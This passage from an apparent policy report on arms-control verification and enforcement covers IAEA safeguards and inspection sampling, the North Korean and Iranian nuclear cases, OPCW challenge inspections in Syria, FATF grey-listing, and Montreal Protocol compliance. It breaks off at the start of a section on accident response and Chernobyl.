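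Material can also collect inside the equipment. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The operator said it was dust in the sealed boxes where staff handled the plutonium, and recovered most of it by taking the equipment apart. Nobody had stolen anything, but for several years nobody could have ruled out theft from the accounts alone.

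Cameras and seals give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the accuracy of the scales. If records show 60 kg of plutonium missing, either the measurements are wrong or the plutonium has left the building. Plutonium can leave only through certain doors and pipes, so cameras and radiation detectors at those points can show whether anything passed. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, because a person who breaks it cannot easily replace it with an identical one. In 2025 the IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in operation and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

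Gaps in coverage weaken this evidence. Inspectors must know about every exit, which is one reason they check the design of the building. A power cut can also leave a gap, which they have to fill by measuring everything again. The government can also remove the equipment. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, and inspectors could not afterwards work out how many centrifuges the country had made.

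### How many items to check

Inspectors who measure a random sample can still have a good chance of catching a fraud. Suppose a store holds N cans and someone has tampered with d of them. If inspectors pick n cans at random, each altered can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors choose the highest chance of a miss that they will accept, β, and solve for the size of the sample:

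**n = N(1 − β^(1/d))**

If a store holds 300 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a cheat could get 8 kg by emptying four. Inspectors who accept a 10% chance of missing all four must check 300 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 131.3 cans, rounded up to 132. The cheat could instead take a little from many cans, which leaves more altered cans to find but makes each one harder to recognise.

| How the cheat takes 8 kg | Altered cans | Cans to check for a 90% chance of detection | Measurement needed |
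|---|---|---|---|
| Empties cans | 4 | 132 | A quick radiation check |
| Takes half of each | 8 | 76 | A more careful measurement |
| Takes 5% of each | 80 | 9 | Laboratory analysis |

Inspectors do not know which method the cheat has used, so they combine three kinds of check. They can send samples from nine cans to the laboratory, measure another 67 carefully and quickly check 56 more, for a total of 132 cans.

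Inspectors have much less work if they accept a lower chance of detection. For a 50% chance of finding four emptied cans, they need to check only 48. That chance may still be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is severe.

The formula assumes that every measurement reveals the tampering it is meant to detect, and that nobody can predict which cans the inspectors will choose or swap cans after the choice is made. An operator who can do either may escape detection, however large the sample.

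### The annual conclusion

Once a year the agency reports a conclusion for each state, based on its visits and other information. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 nuclear plants and other places, according to El Balad News, an Egyptian news site. That is about two visits per site, though a reprocessing plant gets far more attention than a hospital with a few grams of uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, when the number of visits was similar. That is between four and five days per visit.

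The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and drew conclusions for all but the 11 that still had the old reporting exemption. It gave 75 states the broader conclusion, and for another 95 it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

Even the broader conclusion means only that analysts evaluated all the information they had and found no sign of a violation, which does not prove that there was none. The agency can also draw a conclusion for part of a country. For 2025 it drew no conclusion about the material that Iran had previously declared at several plants, and the European Union told the Board of this with "grave concern".

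### The plutonium that North Korea did not declare

North Korea sent its first declaration to the IAEA on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors began work that month and took samples of the plutonium, the liquid waste and the dust in the equipment. By July they knew something in the declaration was wrong.

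Two tests contradicted the declaration. One used the age of the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in 14.35 years. When workers separate plutonium, they remove the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. The share of plutonium-241 that has decayed after t years is:

**1 − 2^(−t/14.35)**

This gives 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the traces should have been the same age. The agency's analysts found different ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

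The other test compared the plutonium with the waste. Both should have come from the same fuel and contained matching mixtures of isotopes, but they did not. The obvious explanation was that North Korea had separated more plutonium from other fuel. The samples could not show how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the extra amount could be "grams or kilograms", a range that runs from a laboratory experiment to material for a bomb.

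The best way to find out was to measure the rest of the waste. Inspectors suspected that North Korea kept some of it at two sites near the reprocessing plant. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit one of them, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. The officials saw only the part above ground and learned later that there was another floor below. When the agency asked to return, North Korea refused. It said the building was unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected that the agency was using information from another country. The agency answered that its own samples had created the doubt, and that a military site was not exempt if inspectors had good reason to go there.

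On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a *special inspection*, which lets the agency ask for access beyond the usual places when it cannot otherwise do its job. The agency had used this power only once before, in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation. The Board then looked at the American satellite photographs. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, successive pictures showed earth, grass and trees covering the waste area. On 25 February the Board called the access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

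On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and four days later it said it could not receive inspectors. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the UN Security Council. Blix offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites, but the special inspection never took place.

Samples containing a few specks of dust were enough to show that a secretive government's declaration could not be true. But to find out how much plutonium was missing, inspectors needed permission to enter a building. The agency has never requested a special inspection in another unwilling state, not even in Syria after the bombing of its suspected reactor. Another refusal would have embarrassed the agency, but its reluctance to request special inspections has also made its power to do so less credible.

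The Board based its finding mainly on North Korea's refusal to provide the access and information its safeguards agreement required, and did not depend on proof of hidden plutonium. Designers of other agreements would do well to let such a refusal support a finding without proof of the suspected violation. Otherwise, a state could keep inspectors out, destroy the evidence and then argue that nothing had been proved.

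### Chemical plants and their secrets

Chemical inspectors have a different problem, which is that thousands of ordinary factories make or use substances that could go into a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these substances into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into ink. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics. The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

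Governments declare these plants, and OPCW inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. The rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals. A country's single small plant for Schedule 1 chemicals gets two inspections a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and less sensitive plants get at least 120 hours. The convention also limits yearly visits to the less sensitive plants to three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, with a maximum of 20, so a country with 200 sites would have at most 13.

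Companies worry that inspectors will learn how they make their products. For the most intrusive inspections, the convention addresses this concern through *managed access*, rules that let the host hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Staff can put away documents, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical. At large sites, the host can let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, provided that the inspectors choose them at random.

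The host cannot use these rights just to keep inspectors out, because Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. If it closes a room, it has to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as photographs or a look through the door.

Managed access reduces the chance that inspectors find banned work, and a designer can estimate by how much. If a site has 50 rooms, with banned work in two of them, inspectors who may enter ten at random have a 36% chance of reaching either one. For a 90% chance, the sampling formula gives 35 rooms. Inspectors can do better if they have a tip about where to look, but the host may then want to know who supplied it.

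### The inspection nobody has requested

Any party to the convention that suspects a violation can request a *challenge inspection* anywhere in the accused country, including at undeclared sites. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, votes within 12 hours to stop it. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, this takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, so an inspection proceeds if eleven members don't vote to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes to begin.

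The accused state can have as little as 12 hours' warning before inspectors land. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it must take them to the edge of the site, where they can watch vehicles leaving, but it has up to 108 hours to let them in. A small laboratory could clean up a good deal in that time, though traces of some chemicals survive cleaning.

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The threat of inspection may have deterred some countries from cheating, but deterrence cannot fully explain the lack of requests. The United States publicly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first years without requesting a challenge inspection, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

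Several other explanations are more plausible. The state that requests an inspection must say what it suspects and where, which may reveal how it found out. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused government will claim they cleared it. The accused state or its friends may respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser's laboratories. Every potential accuser faces similar risks, so each has a reason to wait for another state to act. The first request will also look more hostile the longer states go without making one.

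Governments also have easier options than a challenge inspection. They can ask the suspected state for clarification, or the OPCW can send a team under another procedure. The Director-General can begin an investigation after serious allegations that chemical weapons have been used, and a team can leave in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). In Syria, the OPCW used a fact-finding mission from 2014. No single government had to take the blame for starting it, which probably did much to make a challenge inspection look unnecessary.

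But an investigation of an attack examines the place where people were hurt, while a challenge inspection could examine the laboratory that made the weapon. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three sites after a chemical attack in Douma. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had reported no banned activity five months earlier. A request would have had few drawbacks and would have tested the American claims about the site, but it might well have produced no evidence. The fact-finding team had to wait a week in Damascus before it could enter Douma, and Syria had years of practice in misleading inspectors. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have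 been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, about four times as many as that government had declared.

Fear of an inconclusive result and the existence of easier procedures seem to explain states' reluctance to request challenge inspections better than the voting rule does, since that rule already favours the accuser. A designer who wants states to use these inspections could let the head of the agency start one without a request from any government. Holding some routinely every year would also help, because an inspection would then not amount to an accusation.

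### Technical conclusions and political findings

Inspectors reach a *technical conclusion* when they establish, for example, that a sample contains enriched uranium or that a declaration does not fit the evidence. A finding of non-compliance is also a political decision, because governments vote on it knowing what may follow. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board's 35 member governments then decide whether to call it non-compliance. The two stages can overlap, as in 1993, when Director General Hans Blix used the term "non-compliance" before the Board voted.

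Governments can put pressure on an inspectorate before they vote on a finding. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in November 2024 the Board asked the agency for a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work by spring 2025. The governments that sponsored the request wanted grounds for a formal finding. Governments chose the subject and the deadline, but the technical work drew on years of samples and documents, and nothing suggests that the Board dictated its results. In June 2025, Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* gave the conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. The Board found Iran in non-compliance three days later.

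Similar evidence does not always lead to the same finding. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. The Board waited until September 2005 to call this non-compliance, largely because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted time. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. Leniency was reasonable because South Korea had disclosed the work voluntarily and the quantity was trivial, but South Korea also had powerful allies on the Board.

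The voting rule determines how many governments an accused state needs to win over to block a finding. The IAEA's Board can make a finding by a simple majority of those who vote for or against. The OPCW's Executive Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. Under the OPCW's rule, a board of 35 would need 24 votes.

| IAEA finding | For | Against | Abstained | Would it pass with two thirds of all members? |
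|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Iran, 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | No |
| Syria, 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | No |
| Iran, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some of the governments that abstained might have voted differently under another rule. Still, three of the four findings would have been at risk of failing. A higher threshold gives a finding more authority when it passes, but it also lets a determined minority block a finding against an ally.

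In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Council condemned the attacks in July with 29 votes, one more than it needed.

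Governments that cannot win the vote may attack the technical work instead. In 2019, documents leaked from the OPCW showed that two of its inspectors disagreed with its report on the Douma attack. Russia and Syria cited the documents as proof that the organisation had given in to Western pressure. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence, and a later investigation blamed the Syrian air force. The dispute might have done less damage if the original report had explained the disagreement and why the other experts were not persuaded. An agency can reduce this risk by recording dissent in its reports and, as the OPCW already does, by splitting each sample between several laboratories that do not know where it came from.

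## Responding to a violation

The IAEA and the OPCW can do little to punish the violations they detect. Only governments can cut off trade, freeze bank accounts or use force. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, warns that both agencies rely on the major powers for enforcement. Anyone designing a similar agency therefore has to plan how a finding will lead to a penalty, because a case can stall for years after the finding.

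### From the inspectors to the Security Council

A nuclear case goes through up to seven steps:

1. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who usually spends months asking the government for an explanation.
2. The Director General reports to the Board, which can tell the state to put things right.
3. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. It can also act if inspectors are simply unable to verify that the state has diverted nothing.
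4. The Board reports the case to the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. The Security Council decides whether to discuss it. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and no country has a veto.
6. To order anything, the Council again needs nine votes, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto the decision.
7. If the Council orders sanctions, each government has to apply them through its own laws and report back, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain.

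The IAEA's statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. The Board has often treated the finding and the report as separate decisions. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it the following February. After its June 2025 finding, it waited almost 15 months. Delay can be useful, because a government that fears being reported may negotiate, but delay also gives a violator more time.

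In June 1994 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency used one of the agency's few penalties and cut off most technical aid to North Korea. North Korea left the agency three days later.

The table lists the Board's main reports to the Security Council and the delay before each one, measured from when the first serious evidence reached the agency or the public.

| State | First evidence | Report | Delay | What the Council did | What followed |
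|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1991 | 1 month | Demanded full disclosure; sanctions were already in force | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | July 1992 | April 1993 | 9 months | Asked it to admit inspectors | A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production |
| North Korea | December 2002 | February 2003 | 2 months | Took no action for three years | First nuclear test in 2006 |
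| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | 3 months | Welcomed its decision to disarm | Libya gave up its programme |
| Iran | August 2002 | February 2006 | 3½ years | Ordered a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions | The 2015 nuclear deal |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | 3 years | Discussed the case | Still unresolved when the government fell in 2024 |
| Iran | Early 2019 | September 2026 | 7½ years | Discussed the case | Inspectors remain shut out of the bombed plants |

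The Board also reported Romania in 1992, over a small experiment under the previous government, but the new government had asked it to.

The Iraqi and Libyan cases moved quickly because Iraq had just lost a war and Libya had confessed. Only the 2006 report on Iran led directly to new sanctions. The Council imposed none on North Korea until North Korea tested long-range missiles and then a nuclear weapon in 2006. Seven reports are too few to estimate a success rate, but even a nine-month delay is far too long when a well-prepared state can turn plutonium into bomb parts within weeks.

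### The 2015 deal with Iran

The Council's sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, although American and European limits on its oil sales and banks probably hurt it more. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. American officials estimated that these and other limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

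Iran also accepted more checking than any other country. It applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors into its main enrichment plant every day if they asked. The agency monitored uranium from the mines onwards and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To build a secret plant, Iran would therefore have needed a secret supply of both uranium and centrifuges.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency 14 days to resolve a dispute over access to undeclared sites. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission had eight members and could decide by five votes, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

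The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors. President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He argued that the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages. It ended the extra inspections in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% two months later.

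The Board's finding of June 2025 was about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, which the agency had been asking Iran to explain since 2019. Enriching to 60% did not in itself violate Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets no limit on enrichment. The 2015 deal did set a limit, but by then the United States had left the deal and Iran no longer observed it.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June, the day after the finding. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, has published what it says is the text of the agency's latest report, which describes how the inspections ended. The agency stopped its inspections as soon as the attacks began, and at the end of June it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The Director General,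 Rafael Grossi, replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

### Sanctions that nobody could veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran foresaw that Russia or China might protect Iran in the Security Council, so they reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote and so let the sanctions return. Diplomats called this *snapback*.

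Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. A proposal to keep the sanctions suspended won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

But Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions. They say the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and the Council has no further role (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). A year later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The American ambassador said his country would form its own panel and invite others to join. Several governments had done the same for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's panel on that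 country in 2024.

Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but restoring the panel that checks how governments apply them still required an ordinary vote. An agreement that copies this mechanism should also restore monitoring and its budget automatically.

### What the IAEA can see in Iran

Inspections partly resumed in late 2025. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and in November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution asking for information on the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

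A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed plants.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called this "an exercise in futility" in Agence France-Presse's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). So far he seems to be right. The Council met on 27 October only because Russia and China could not veto the decision to hold a meeting.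 Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper, says that decision passed by 11 votes to two. Russia's ambassador told the meeting that there was no legal basis for discussing Iran's programme.

By the start of December 2026 the agency knew very little about Iran's nuclear work:

| Subject | What the agency knows |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspectors last visited in September 2026 |
| The bombed enrichment plants | No access since June 2025; satellites show only the outside |
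| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% | An estimate of the stock before the strikes; the agency believes that more than 200 kg is at one site |
| A newer enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025; the agency has never inspected it |

The agency had planned to visit the plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material. The agency could no longer rule out that Iran was making a bomb, though this is not evidence that it was.

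The Western governments and Iran disagree about who is to blame. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that inspectors were ready to return and that no technical reason prevented it (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

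Iran is right that inspectors could not work safely everywhere. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American and Iranian forces were still attacking each other in mid-November. But Iran could have sent the agency a written account of its uranium without admitting inspectors. It probably has a military reason not to, since a list of storage sites would help anyone planning to bomb them.

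### Did verification fail in Iran?

Arguably, verification worked in Iran and governments wasted the results. The inspectors found Iran's early violations, confirmed that it was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 deal, and measured its growing stockpile after the deal began to collapse. The United States under Trump left the deal while Iran was broadly observing it, and nothing the inspectors could have done differently would have prevented that.

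The opposing argument is that an agency without force cannot protect an agreement. Iran withheld explanations about the uranium traces for six years and removed cameras in 2022. The Board criticised it in repeated resolutions, and Iran responded to several by expanding enrichment or reducing access. On this view, accurate reports were of little use because Iran had no reason to fear them.

The argument that politics failed fits the years up to 2020 much better. After that, the agency's weakness mattered more, because Iran was limiting what inspectors could see and faced almost no consequences. This does not show that force would have protected the agreement. When Israel and the United States used force, they wrecked the known enrichment plants, which may have set Iran back, but the agency then lost track of a stockpile it had been measuring. Without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can say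 with much confidence whether Iran is now further from a bomb.

The attacks may also discourage other states from making declarations. Iran told the agency about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and within days strikes had hit the tunnels where diplomats think the plant is. There is no evidence that Israel or the United States learned of the site from the agency, but that may not reassure a government that fears attack. An agreement could at least specify what happens to inspections after an attack on a declared site, including who guarantees the inspectors' safety and how soon the state must account for its material.

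### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Chemical attacks in Syria led governments to look for a way round the Security Council veto. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but its mandate did not let it say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

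One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Russia rejected the evidence and, between 24 October and 17 November 2017, vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then closed. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions based on the investigation's earlier findings.

Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW's conference, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The decision needed 71 votes, two thirds of those cast for or against. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference take measures to ensure compliance.

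The new Investigation and Identification Team wrote the April 2020 report that blamed Syrian government forces. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the places where it had made them. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to hold office in the organisation and to sit on the Council.

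This was the first such suspension in the OPCW's history, and it did Syria little material harm. The organisation could not have gone much further. The convention forbids it to remove a member, although Wasil writes that it can. The rule is sensible because an expelled government might claim it no longer had to admit inspectors.

Syria's old government never gave a full account of its chemical weapons. The OPCW gained real access only after that government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's head visited Damascus two months later, and in March 2025 his teams began visiting suspected sites, taking samples and collecting documents with the new government's help. The earlier suspension did little to bring this about. The 2018 vote was still worthwhile, because it kept an official investigation going when witnesses and samples might otherwise have been lost.

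### Pressure from banks

Some international bodies put pressure on governments without going through the Security Council. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 members, including two regional organisations, and a small secretariat in Paris, but no founding treaty. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

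Experts from other countries review each government's laws against the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), then judge how well the system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses normally has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with it. Reviewers visit to confirm the reforms before the country comes off the list. The FATF puts the worst cases on a blacklist and can call on its members to restrict dealings with those countries. In recent years the blacklist has consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

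Banks treat the grey list as a warning and ask more questions about payments from a listed country, which makes business there slower and more expensive, though the list does not oblige anyone to stop lending. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that after a listing the money flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. Some of that money might have left anyway, because the weaknesses that put a country on the list also worry investors. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime. This may overstate the change in practice, because new laws are easier to count than honest enforcement.

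The pressure works best on countries that depend on foreign banks and want to keep access to them. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates both carried out reforms and left the FATF's grey list in 2024. Iran and North Korea have been on the blacklist for most of the time since about 2010, partly because other sanctions had already cut them off from foreign banks. Powerful allies can also protect a country, because the FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted Russia, despite several requests from Ukraine.

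### Help first, then trade limits

The Montreal Protocol relies on both trade limits and aid. Its parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would therefore have lost suppliers and customers, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Developing countries received more time to phase out the chemicals, and since 1991 a fund financed by richer countries has covered the agreed extra costs of doing so.

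If a party misses a target, another party or the secretariat can raise the matter, or the party can report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten countries, two from each of five regions, looks into the reasons and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. The parties have a published list of possible measures: they can offer help with money, technology or reporting, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade.

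The procedure had its first serious test in 1995, when Russia admitted that it could not stop making ozone-destroying chemicals by the following year. The parties supported financial aid but tied it to progress reports and limits on Russia's exports. Russia objected to the limits but stayed in the treaty. Foreign donors then paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000, about five years late.

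Russia received aid and also faced trade limits, so their effects cannot be separated. The procedure also works better when a government admits a problem than when it hides the problem or does not know about it. When scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, the parties asked for information and discussed better monitoring but never formally found China in non-compliance. The offer of help would also be hard to copy in a nuclear or biological treaty. Paying a state to stop a dangerous activity is reasonable if the activity began before the ban, but if it began afterwards, the payment could encourage other states to do the same.

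### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on enforcement. It collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 best. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments wanted, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security mostly did not.

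Hoffman and colleagues also examined which treaty features were associated with better results. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature that negotiators control that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. This supports Downs and colleagues' view that demanding agreements need penalties, and counts against the hope that reporting and transparency alone will be enough.

But governments may accept penalties, as they may accept inspections, mainly where they already mean to comply or where cheating is easy to punish. Researchers have also studied some subjects, such as human rights, far more than others, and the 82 studies cover a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. An average can also hide individual treaties that worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no penalties of its own, yet Fuhrmann and Lupu found that its members were less likely to seek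 nuclear weapons. The review is a good reason to think about enforcement early, but it is not a basis for choosing a particular penalty.

### What to settle before the first violation

Once a state is suspected of a violation, its allies will resist any new rule that might be used against it. Negotiators therefore have to agree on how violations will be handled before anyone knows which state will commit the first one.

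A response procedure first needs a *trigger*, the event that starts the response. This could be a proven violation, a refusal of access that lasts more than a fixed number of days, or a failure to account for material. The agreement should excuse a refusal of access if inspectors would be in danger, but let the agency decide whether the danger is real.

The voting rule matters most when the accused state has a powerful ally. Under snapback and in WTO disputes, the penalty goes ahead unless governments agree to stop it. This protects a finding of violation from a veto, but it may make governments more reluctant to reach such a finding. A reasonable compromise is to make mild penalties automatic and require a two-thirds vote for severe ones. However, no voting rule can force a major power to apply sanctions that it considers illegal.

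Graded steps give a state a reason to stop early, since it can still avoid the next penalty. Deadlines are as important as the steps. An agreement could combine the Iran deal's 24 days for a dispute over access, the 90 days Syria had to correct its declaration and snapback's 30 days, for a total of 144 days, or nearly five months. If detection took two months and the penalty took four to have an effect, the whole response would take just under 11 months. That is fast enough if breakout takes a year, but not if it takes six months.

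Negotiators also have to decide who will bear the losses from penalties, because penalties hurt the countries that impose them. In an invented example, 20 governments would each gain 10 and lose 3 if they all stopped trading with a violator, a net gain of 7 each. But if the benefit grows evenly with the number taking part, each government adds only 0.5 to its own gain by joining and still loses 3, so it would do better to leave the job to the others.

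Under the UN Charter, a country whose economy suffers because it carries out sanctions can consult the Security Council but has no right to compensation. Jordan was in this position in 1990, when the UN banned trade with Iraq, Jordan's main trading partner. A fund that all parties pay into from the start would spread the cost more fairly, and governments are much more likely to agree on their shares before they know whose trade will suffer.

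## Responding to accidents and sudden events

A reactor can explode, a new disease can spread or a company can lose control of an AI system without any government breaking an agreement. Other countries then need a warning and practical information, often within hours. The government of the country where the event began may prefer to keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of losing trade, especially if others will treat a warning as an admission of wrongdoing.

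A response has up to six steps. Somebody notices the event, and the government concerned notifies others. Experts assess how serious it is, and officials meet to decide what to do. Other countries may send help, and investigators later establish the cause.

| Step | What has to exist beforehand | Need for permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Instruments, and operators with a duty to report | High, at the plants, laboratories and companies |
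| Notify | A known contact who answers at any hour | High, but a few people are enough |
| Assess | Criteria for what counts as serious | A small team, with outside experts on call |
| Convene | A rule about who can call a meeting | A small secretariat |
| Send help | Lists of people and equipment, and money | A few coordinators; governments can lend the rest |
| Investigate | A right of access and trained people | Depends on how quickly the evidence disappears |

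### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April a radiation alarm went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 km away, where staff at first looked for a leak in their own reactor. Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the radioactivity came from the Soviet Union and asked Moscow about it. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, the Soviet government admitted to an accident in a few sentences read out on television.

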